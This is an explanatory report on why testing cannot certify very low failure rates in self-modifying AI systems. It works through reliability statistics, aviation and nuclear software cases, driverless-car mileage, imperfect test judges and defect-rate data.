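# Limits of Testing for Rare Failures in Self-Modified AI Systems

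## What can testing show about an AI system that changes itself?

Software testing means running a program on some inputs and checking the results. Developers rely on it to decide whether a program is fit for use, and AI companies to decide whether a new model is fit for release. Its well-known weakness is that it covers only the inputs tested. This rarely matters much for a word processor, but it matters a great deal when the worst failures are rare and serious. It matters even more when the program keeps changing, because earlier results come from a version that is no longer running.

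A self-modified AI system can be hard to test on both counts. A system is self-modified if it, or an earlier version of it, has changed its code, tools, training or weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training and uses to compute its output).

### An example, and the terms

A hypothetical coding assistant repairs faults in other people's software. It consists of a language model, which is a neural network that produces text, and ordinary program code that feeds the model files, runs commands and writes edits to disk. The assistant rewrites its own routine for splitting long files into blocks of 1,000 lines, which the model reads one at a time. The new routine is faster and handles very long files better, but it contains a mistake. When a file's length is an exact multiple of 1,000 lines, the routine drops the final block, and the assistant saves the file without its last 1,000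 lines.

That mistake is a *defect*, a fault in a system's code, weights or set-up that makes it behave wrongly on some inputs. A *failure* occurs each time the assistant cuts the end off somebody's file. The defect can stay in the code for years without causing a failure if the assistant never receives a file of the length that triggers it.

How often a system fails depends on the inputs it receives in service. Its *conditions of use* are the probability distribution of those inputs, that is, which inputs arrive and how often each does; reliability engineers call this the operational profile. The *failure rate* is the probability of a failure on one use, or in one hour, under stated conditions of use. Suppose that one task in 50 involves a file of a thousand lines or more, and that one such file in 1,000 has a length that triggers the defect. The failure rate is then one in 50,000 tasks.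 But if a customer's database exports its records in files of exactly 1,000 lines, and that length triggers the defect, the same assistant fails every time it handles one. A failure rate is therefore meaningful only for particular conditions of use. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) says that anyone who calls a system dependable must name the property they mean, the environment they assume and the level of dependability they claim, preferably as a number.

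A person or program, the *judge*, also has to decide whether each run was a failure. For a coding assistant, the judge is usually the set of automatic tests that comes with the software under repair, and if those tests never cover the lost thousand lines, the run is recorded as a success. A judge can also accurately apply the wrong criterion. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) gives a simplified account of the accident in which an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft's software blocked reverse thrust until it received pulses from turning wheels, which the designers took as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned, so the wheels did not turn. The software had met its written requirement, so a judge who checked it against that requirement would have passed it.

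A *version* is the system between two modifications, and a *gate* is a check that a modification must pass before the system adopts it. Suppose the assistant's gate is a set of 500 repair tasks, and a new version must solve at least as many as the old one did. If those tasks resemble the ones the assistant gets in service, the gate will miss the file-cutting defect about 99 times in 100.

### Why nobody can try every input

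The standard statement of the problem comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote that developers can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" The sentence appears in *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970), whose first edition is dated August 1969, and in *Structured programming*, a shorter working paper he wrote the same month. By "bugs" he meant what this report calls defects.

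Dijkstra gave the example of a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. In principle, one could check the circuit by trying all 2⁵⁴ (about 18 quadrillion) possible multiplications, but at some tens of microseconds each, that would have taken more than 10,000 years. He also concluded that the multiplier would perform practically none of these multiplications in its working life, yet its users would need every one to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will ask for.

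Modern hardware can test every case in that example. A computer that checks a billion products a second would finish in about seven months, and a thousand such computers would finish in an afternoon. But a function of two 64-bit numbers, the ordinary size on a present-day processor, has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion computers that each check a billion inputs a second would need some 11 trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A coding assistant receives much larger inputs, which include written instructions and whole collections of files. Its *input space*, the set of all inputs or sequences of inputs and actions that the system could encounter, is far too large to test exhaustively.

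Testing can prove some small pieces of software correct by covering every case. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the example of a function on calendar dates. Running it on every date within 10,000 years of today proves it correct for those dates, and a laptop can easily run all seven million or so cases. Jackson also grants that exhaustive testing works for some small components, but he writes that a typical test run of a whole system covers a vanishingly small share of the possible situations.

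Testers cannot fill the gaps between the inputs they have tried by reasoning from nearby ones, because, as Jackson argues, a successful test of software on one input gives no information about a similar but distinct one. For example, the assistant handles files of 2,999 and 3,001 lines correctly but ruins one of 3,000 lines. Engineers can reason this way about physical things, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. The National Research Council's committee gave this continuity as the reason why a few measurements can establish the quality of a physical product.

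A *black-box test* looks only at inputs and outputs. Dijkstra argued that such tests can only sample a mechanism's behaviour, and that to be convinced a program is correct, one has to use its structure. In the example, a programmer who reads the faulty routine may spot in a minute an error that tests on a hundred thousand random files could miss. It is much less clear what reading the structure would mean for the language model inside the assistant, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers.

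### What a test can support

A test can support at least three different claims, and Dijkstra's remark rules out only the most ambitious. Testing can do more than find defects, though people often quote the remark as if it could not.

Testing can show that a defect exists, and one failure is enough. If, in one run out of 500, the assistant returns a file that is a thousand lines short, something in the system is at fault. The test itself must be correct, though, since a faulty test can reject a correct repair.

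One can also claim that the failure rate is below some bound, such as one task in a thousand. Testing can support this claim without contradicting Dijkstra's remark. The support is statistical, so it comes with a confidence level, and a tighter bound requires more tests. For a bound of one in a thousand at 99% confidence, Jackson gives about 5,000 tests without a failure. The claim also depends on assumptions that the test itself cannot check. The test tasks must be a random sample from the conditions of use, the judge must recognise failures, and the version in service must be the version tested. If the assistant gains a new kind of customer or rewrites itself overnight, the test no longer supports the bound, even if nobody has found a fault in the test.

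The strongest claim about a system is that it cannot fail. Testing can establish this only if the tests cover every possible input and every result is judged correctly. Even that would not be enough for a language model, because such systems usually pick their words partly at random and can fail on an input they handled well before. When testing cannot establish the claim, it needs a proof, or something close to one, based on the system's structure.

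How strong a claim testing must support depends on the damage a failure would do. A cut-off file is a nuisance if the customer keeps backups, so showing that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand may be enough. If nobody can undo the failure, the tolerable rate is so low that establishing it takes an enormous amount of testing. A clean test record does not show that failure is impossible, but the amount of testing needed makes it tempting to treat the record that way.

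### Proof or test as the ground for a change

Proof is much stronger than testing, and one design for a self-improving system relies on it instead of tests. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in a technical report (*Gödel Machines*, 2003), changes its code only after it has proved that the change is worth making.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms, the formal statements that the proofs start from. The axioms describe the hardware step by step, the initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which is a numerical measure of success such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the software together with a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving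 the code alone. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the searcher. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search for something better, so the proof also shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting. From this, Schmidhuber proves that each such change is globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

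This very strict gate guarantees utility, but not the absence of defects. A Gödel machine that maximizes expected reward could adopt the routine that cuts off files, with a flawless proof, if the speed gained on 49,999 tasks outweighed the penalty its utility function assigned to one ruined file. (Schmidhuber notes that the utility function could be written around the worst case instead.) The proof also depends on the axioms. If they misdescribe the environment, even a valid proof doesn't show that the change will be useful in the real one.

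In practice, most of these proofs cannot be obtained. Schmidhuber acknowledged that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any formal system that includes arithmetic is either flawed or leaves some true statements without a proof. The machine must therefore pass over improvements that it cannot prove, and a real machine must also pass over those whose proofs it cannot find with the time and memory it has. He wrote that humans cannot do much either where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. But humans adopt unproved improvements every day after trying them, and later builders took the same approach. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, call it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Their example is a coding agent that gains a new testing tool. One would expect the tool to help, but a tool designed for a different set-up may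 confuse the agent, and the outcome depends on how the underlying model was trained, which no one has axioms to describe.

So Zhang and colleagues' system relies on testing. It is a coding agent that edits its own Python code around a language model whose weights stay fixed. The procedure picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reviews logs of its own attempts at a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a score), proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent then takes the benchmark, starting with ten tasks and continuing to more if it scores well. The procedure discards the agent if it no longer runs or can no longer edit code. Otherwise the agent joins the archive, where a higher score makes it more likely to become a parent. Scores rose considerably over the 80 rounds. Zhang and colleagues ran every round in isolated environments under human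 oversight, and the agents could not change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents.

Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent with a better benchmark score is a better coder, and so a better editor of its own code. That is reasonable for average ability, but a defect that occurs once in 50,000 tasks barely changes a score on a few hundred. Their archive came to include agents with better ways of handling long inputs, the same sort of change as the assistant's new routine. A gate that correctly applied a score criterion would accept that routine.

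### Self-modification in 2026

Agents that rewrite themselves in a closed loop are still mostly research projects, but milder forms of self-modification are common. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) reports that current agents use feedback to revise their prompts, code, tools, stored memories, choice of model, training settings and sometimes their learning rules. Its classification also includes changes to the gate, the part that selects and approves other changes.

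At the large laboratories, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, under human direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In September, Raj's *AI is now building AI* described a newer Anthropic index, according to which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic counted no area as fully autonomous. OpenAI's *the work now within reach* reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation. OpenAI says its people still set the priorities and decide what to deploy. All these figures come from the companies themselves.

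Some of the gates are now AI systems too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change to the codebase before it can merge. When the company ran this reviewer over past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

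## How many failure-free tests certify a very low failure rate?

Suppose the developers of the coding assistant want to show that it fails on fewer than one task in 1,000. They draw tasks at random from its conditions of use, run them and check each result. Even if no task fails, they need to know how many tasks they must run before they can rely on the result.

### Three divided by the failure rate

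An assistant with failure rate p completes n independent tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it fails on one task in 1,000, it completes 500 tasks without a failure about 61% of the time, so 500 failure-free tasks are weak evidence against that rate. It completes 3,000 without a failure only about 5% of the time, and a worse assistant does so less often. If developers require 3,000 failure-free tasks, they will pass an assistant that fails this often or more at most one time in 20. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

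For other rates, the number of tests n needed for 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3.0, so n is about 3/p. For 99% confidence, the numerator is ln 0.01, about −4.6, so n is about 4.6/p. Jackson's figure of 5,000 tests for a rate of one in 1,000 at 99% confidence is rounded up from 4,603. The size of the input space does not appear in the formula, though it affects how hard it is to draw a fair sample.

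| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests, 95% confidence | Clean tests, 99% confidence | Tests if one fails, 95% confidence | Time for the clean 95% run at one test a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 | 3.5 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 5 weeks |
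| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million | 11 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million | 9.5 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 95 years |

A coding task takes minutes. At ten minutes each, the 3 million failure-free tasks needed to certify a failure rate of one in a million would take one machine 57 years, or 1,000 machines three weeks. A large company could pay for that once, though perhaps not for every new version.

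A single failure raises the number of tests needed by more than half. The probability of at most one failure in n tests, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, must now be 5% or less, which requires about 4.7/p tests. With two failures the developers need about 6.3/p tests, and with ten they need about 17/p. These figures hold only if the developers fix the number of tests in advance. If they plan 3,000 tasks, see one failure and then extend the run to 4,744, the assistant gets a second chance to pass, and the risk of accepting one with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

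They might prefer to repair the defect, but the repair produces a different program. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that nothing limits how much harm a bad repair can do. His conservative advice is to treat the repaired program as new and to count only the failure-free tests since the repair.

### What a clean record predicts

A confidence level describes how often a testing procedure misleads the people who use it, but someone about to hand the assistant 3,000 files wants to know how likely it is to process them all without a failure. The tester can estimate this with Bayesian statistics. They start with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that represents what they believe before the test, and update it with the results.

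A tester with no idea of the failure rate p might choose the uniform prior, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n clean tests, the updated distribution has the density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. At a given p, the next m tests all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, and averaging that over the updated distribution gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This is barely more than a half when m equals n, so after 3,000 clean tasks, the next 3,000 have only about an even chance of all being clean. If one of the first 3,000 failed, the chance drops to about one in four.

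Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for software that runs continuously. With no prior belief about the failure rate, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). An even chance of surviving another billion hours therefore requires first observing a billion hours without a failure.

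This is consistent with the rule of three. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the failure rate exceeds p after n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, which is again about 5% for a rate of one in 1,000 after 3,000 tests. But a rate well under one in 1,000 can still produce a failure in 3,000 tasks. For example, an assistant that fails once in 4,000 tasks on average has about a 53% chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

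An experienced team knows more than the uniform prior assumes, since that prior treats an assistant that fails on most tasks as just as likely as one that fails on fewer than half. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much such knowledge would have to contribute if software needed an even chance of running for a million hours without failure and had completed a failure-free test of 1,000 hours. To conclude that the software met the requirement, one observer must have believed before the test that it had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, which the test then raised to 50%. With the other prior they worked through, the starting belief was 49.9%. In both cases the confidence comes almost entirely from the prior, so the observer needs good grounds for the prior from somewhere other than the test.

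### Software that lives depend on

Aircraft controls must meet far stricter failure limits than a coding assistant. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such software. Their main example is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. One copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. Ten thousand copies would still need 114 years, and Butler and Finelli wrote that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies. Even these times are too short for a sound statistical claim, because they are only the average time to the first failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the limit would take three times as long, with no failures.

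Faster testing helps some systems. The expected test time is the time per test multiplied by the number of inputs in a mission, divided by the failure probability allowed for the mission. A flight-control computer handles about ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight involves 360,000 inputs. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Butler and Finelli doubted that many real-time systems are like this, because slow systems usually take longer to compute each answer, and each answer also has to be checked.

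They also considered extrapolating from the debugging record. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the level required in the flight example after 23 repairs. But the 23rd defect would be so rare that testers would need an average of 340,000 years to find it.

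Having three teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote does not remove the need for long tests, because the versions may not fail independently. If each fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers can check the first figure and calculate the second from it, but the calculation relies on independence. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard, so different programmers get them wrong. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly would take too long. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely reveal no joint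 failure. The same problem arises when several language models check one another's work and someone multiplies their error rates as if their mistakes were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini argued more generally that no kind of evidence then available could establish a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour. That requirement is not extravagant. They reckoned that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. A good development method does not establish that a product meets the requirement. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products in ten attempts, a tester who started out ignorant of the method's quality should still give the next product a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. A mathematical proof, like the Gödel machine's, is no better than the formal description it starts from. Littlewood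 and Strigini thought that combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not by orders of magnitude.

Their claim is about what engineers can demonstrate before a system goes into service, and engineers may well achieve more than they can demonstrate. Littlewood noted in 2000 that the service records of recent airliners had borne out the safety claims made for them in advance, which is the best reply to anyone who concludes that such software should never fly. But he also cited the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers were no less competent.

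In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back after twenty years and found their message still valid. Requirements had become even stricter. The planned British version of the EPR, a type of nuclear reactor, called for a protection system that fails at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier. They also clarified that what testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. People had wrongly cited them for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, below which nobody can certify software. Faster computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible. With more tests available, they wrote, doubts about the test equipment and the judge of the results matter more.

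Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged a dispute among engineers that is still relevant to AI. Some practitioners they respected thought it pointless to put probabilities on design faults, and wanted better engineering practice instead. They replied that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must believe that it makes accidents less frequent, which is a claim about probability. This seems right, but a regulator would still need some other way to choose a number.

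### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

Driverless cars are a good public example of the rule because their developers publish the mileage. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. Three divided by 1.09 per 100 million gives about 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The blog Driverless Future argued for counting fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and arrived at 291 million miles.

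Miles driven without a death support only an upper bound on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate itself to within 20% would require driving until 96 deaths had occurred, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the mileage estimates from RAND, the driving-technology company Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo all relied on the bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula.

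Waymo, the robotaxi firm owned by Google's parent company, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that about 50 million of those were added in the last three months, so Waymo probably covered the full 275 million in the first half of July.

But those miles included at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a newspaper report on federal crash records, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Nothing in the report suggests that the robotaxi drove badly. However, the human figure of 1.09 includes every death, whoever was to blame, so a fair comparison has to include this one. The newspaper's figures cover only crashes between June 2025 and May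 2026, so Waymo's full record may include other deaths. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. At its recent pace, Waymo would reach the first distance in the spring of 2027 and the second around the start of 2028. Any further death would push the date back again.

At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average American driver would have one death or none about 21% of the time. A fleet five times as safe would have at least one death about 45% of the time. One death would therefore be unsurprising for either fleet. Clubic notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

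The same mileage provides plenty of evidence about more common events. Waymo reports roughly 185 crashes with injuries where its model of human drivers on the same streets predicts 1,026 (82% fewer), and about three with serious injury or death where the model predicts 58 (95% fewer). Chance cannot explain gaps that large, though errors in the human benchmark, which Waymo constructed, could explain part of them. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American insurers, covered about 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

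A car with so few serious crashes plausibly has few fatal ones too, but this inference assumes that the ratio between the two is similar for robot and human drivers. That assumption would be false if a software defect caused one kind of severe crash and no minor ones.

The distance required also depends on where the cars drive. The national death rate covers motorways, country roads and winter weather. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and comes from cities with almost no snow. If human drivers on those streets had half the national death rate, the distance required without a death would double to 550 million miles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, also reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car puts fewer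 people at risk, so its deaths per mile would be lower even if it drove no better.

### Conditions the tests must meet

The 3/p formula is easy to derive, but its conditions are hard to satisfy. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) wrote *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* because engineers kept putting their operating hours into the formula without checking whether it applied.

The tests must come from the real conditions of use, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of test inputs be identical to the distribution in use, not merely similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches a piece of software into maintenance mode. A customer studies years of failure-free records that never include this combination but otherwise match the new use. The customer then installs the software in a place where the combination occasionally occurs, and the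 software fails each time it does.

If tests leave out a small share of the tasks a system meets in service, adding more such tests cannot bring the bound on its overall failure rate below that share. Suppose one in 10,000 of the coding assistant's tasks in service is of a kind its tests never include. Three million clean tests then support a failure rate of at most one in a million on the tested kinds. But the assistant could still fail every time on the untested kind, so the tests support an overall bound of only about one failure in 9,900 tasks. Another 30 million tests of the same sort would barely improve it.

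According to Littlewood's account of Sizewell B, the reactor's software-based protection system was tested intensively before licensing, but the tests were not statistically representative of real demands, so they supported no direct claim about the failure rate. The experts who weighed all the evidence decided that it justified a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, rather than the one in 10,000 originally required. Testers later ran about 46,000 demands, the kind of long statistical test needed to support the stricter figure.

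The tests must also be independent, with the same probability of failure each time. Software that keeps information from one run to the next can violate these conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client whose operating system has logged some 100 million hours without a failure. Because the system carries its internal state from start-up to shut-down, everything it receives in between counts as one long input, and hardly any such input recurs. The 100 million hours therefore amount to only a modest number of tests. A coding assistant that keeps notes between tasks raises the same problem. Its developers can avoid it only by resetting the notes before each test, but then they are no longer testing the assistant that customers use.

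Tests can also be too similar to each other. If 3,000 tasks come from only 100 software projects, and a given defect causes either every task in a project to fail or none, the developers effectively have 100 tests of that defect. The failure-free run then supports an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, not 0.1%.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require the program to be deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output. Language models usually aren't, but this is less serious than it sounds, because the formula needs only a fixed chance of failure on each independent run, whether the randomness comes from the choice of input or from the model's choice of words.

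Some influences on a system never appear in its list of inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case in which a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

### A judge that makes mistakes

The formula also assumes that the judge notices every failure and raises no false alarms. The test suites, people and other models that judge AI systems rarely meet either condition, and the two kinds of error distort the bound in different ways.

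Suppose the judge misses a share m of all failures, at random. Recorded failures then occur at the rate p(1 − m), and a clean record bounds only that product, so the bound on p is 3/(n(1 − m)). After 3 million clean tests, the bound is one in a million if the judge is perfect, two in a million if it misses half of the failures, and one in 100,000 if it misses nine in ten.

Developers can estimate m, the judge's miss rate, by planting known failures. If the judge catches all of 60 planted failures, the rule of three puts m below 5% with 95% confidence. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises by about a twentieth. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and these chances can add up, so developers can claim only 90% confidence in the combined result. They are also assuming that real failures are as easy to spot as planted ones.

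Systematic misses are worse than random ones. A test suite that never checks the end of a file will miss the assistant's file-cutting defect every time, so m is 1 for that defect and the bound is infinite. The same suite might catch 98% of other kinds of failures, so its average catch rate can be high even though it never catches this defect.

False alarms can prevent a failure-free result even if the assistant never makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly fails one good run in 10,000, 3 million tests will produce about 300 false alarms. If the developers count all 300 as real failures, the best bound they can claim is about one in 9,000, over 100 times weaker than the one in a million they wanted. They could instead subtract the false alarms they expect, but the actual number typically varies by about 17 either way, which hides a handful of real failures. Even if they know the false-alarm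 rate exactly and see exactly 300 alarms, the best bound they can claim is about one in 100,000. Reaching one in a million by subtraction would take about 270 million tests, 90 times the original number.

The practical remedy is for a person to examine each alarm. At ten minutes apiece, 300 alarms take 50 hours, which is feasible. But a reviewer who has dismissed 250 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one without much thought, so a high false alarm rate can also raise the miss rate.

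Littlewood and Strigini gave doubt about the judge more weight in 2011 because more tests cannot remove it. Suppose the developers initially think the assistant is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one task in 1,000, and they allow a 1% chance that the judge is broken and passes everything. A very long clean run rules out a faulty assistant with a working judge, but not a faulty assistant with a broken judge, which would produce the same record. The developers end up about 99% sure that the assistant is sound after either 100,000 tests or 100 billion, and they have to test the judge to become surer.

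## Why do the last defects rarely show up in tests?

Tests tend to reveal defects that many inputs trigger long before those that few inputs trigger, so the defects left after testing are mostly ones that few inputs trigger. The coding assistant's file-cutting defect spoils one task in 50,000, and a run of 3,000 random tasks misses it about 94% of the time. A defect that spoils one task in 100 has practically no chance of going undetected in the same run.

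### How much defects differ

Edward Adams of IBM published the best-known measurements in 1984. He analysed design errors that customers had reported in IBM software from 1975 to 1980, according to Ladkin (2005) in *Taking Software Seriously*. The study covered nine of the company's most widely used products. Adams traced every failure report to its origin, according to Cobb and Mills (1990) in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*. He then sorted the defects into eight classes by the average time one user would have to run the program before a given defect caused a failure.

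A defect in the rarest class causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of running time. This rate can still be measured, because if 5,000 customers run the program all the time, one of them will encounter the defect about once a year. Cobb and Mills averaged the data from the nine products and worked out what share of all failures each class causes.

| Average time before one such defect causes a failure | Share of defects | Share of failures |
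|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest classes contain nearly 62% of the defects but cause about 3% of the failures, while the two most frequent classes contain 1.4% of the defects and cause more than half of the failures. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) concluded in *Cleanroom Software Engineering* that a developer could remove more than 60% of the errors in such a product yet lower its failure rate by less than 3%.

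The products were quite different from each other, but the rarest class holds between 31% and 34% of the defects in each. IBM's software was probably not unusual in this respect. *Software reliability*, a report on an experiment that ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs, found that the failure rates of individual errors varied widely enough to invalidate many of the reliability models then in use.

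The effect of testing on such a program can be calculated from Adams's averages. Suppose the program has 100 defects with the spread of rates in the table, the tests imitate real use, and testers repair each defect perfectly the first time it causes a failure.

| Testing, in years of use | Defects left, on average | Failures per year of use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 95 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 81 | 0.10 |
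| 1,000 | 45 | 0.02 |

The first ten years of testing remove only five defects, but removing them prevents more than 60% of the failures. After 1,000 years of testing, the program still has 45 defects but fails only about once in 50 years.

Littlewood found the same diminishing returns in the records of a command and control system. After 6,380 seconds of testing and repair, its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds, nearly 12 times as long, the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds. A more reliable program fails less often, so testers wait longer to find each new defect, and that defect matters less than the earlier ones did. The figures depend on a particular statistical model, but Littlewood reports the same pattern in every set of failure data his research centre had analysed.

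Cobb and Mills used Adams's data to argue for testing with inputs that resemble real use, because such tests find the frequent defects first. By their calculation, these tests lengthen the time between failures 21 times as effectively as tests designed to reach every path through the code. This is good advice for someone who wants fewer failures of any kind, but it treats all failures as equally bad. If one of the 5,000-year defects can destroy a customer's records, a method that leaves most of those defects in place is much less attractive.

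### A bound that needs only the number of defects

Testers never know the failure rates of the defects they have not found. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) showed that testers can still put an upper bound on the remaining failure rate.

A defect that makes the program fail on a share r of all uses stays hidden through T random tests with probability (1 − r)ᵀ, which is almost exactly e^(−rT) when r is small. If a test exposes the defect, the testers repair it and it causes no more failures; otherwise it keeps causing them at rate r. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after T tests is therefore about r × e^(−rT).

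This contribution is tiny when r is large, because the defect has almost certainly gone, and when r is very small, because the defect hardly ever matters. Its derivative with respect to r is (1 − rT)e^(−rT), which is zero at r = 1/T, where the contribution reaches its maximum of 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. So the worst defect is one that testers would expect to trigger exactly once in the whole run, and it has a 37% chance of never appearing. Expected contributions add up, so a program that began with N defects has an expected failure rate of at most N/(eT).

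For 100 defects and a million tests, the bound on the remaining failure rate is 100/(2.718 × 1,000,000), or about one failure in 27,000 uses. The program reaches this bound only if every defect has a failure rate of exactly one in a million. In that case, the testers find about 63 defects, and the other 37 or so together cause about 37 failures in every million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take about 37 million tests.

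A million tests without a failure would support the much stronger claim that the system fails at most about once in 333,000 uses, with 95% confidence. But if developers follow Littlewood's cautious advice, they restart the count from zero after each repair. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound uses the whole history of testing and repair, but it limits only the average failure rate, so an individual program can be worse.

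The bound usually overestimates the failure rate, because real defects cause failures at different rates. For the program with Adams's spread of defects, it gives 0.37 failures a year after 100 years of testing, but the expected figure is 0.10. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that if the rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the bound is about four times too high. They later derived a tighter bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, using evidence that the logarithms of defect rates roughly follow a bell curve.

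Bishop and Bloomfield compared the original bound with several sets of failure records. In an experiment with three versions of a program, which contained 31 distinct defects between them, most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. The one that fell far short came from a faulty repair. In the records of a telephone exchange, the time between failures sometimes exceeded the prediction more than tenfold, and it dropped when engineers installed the system at new sites. These results are fair support for the theory, but they rely partly on hindsight. For the exchange, Bishop and Bloomfield set N at one and a half times the number of defects already known, and a developer who is about to release a program doesn't have that number.

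Developers of ordinary code can estimate N from the length of the program. Ladkin reports that good practice leaves less than one defect per 1,000 lines, or fewer than 100 in a program of 100,000 lines. The best result he knew of, on a smart-card project of that size, was 0.04 per 1,000 lines, or four defects.

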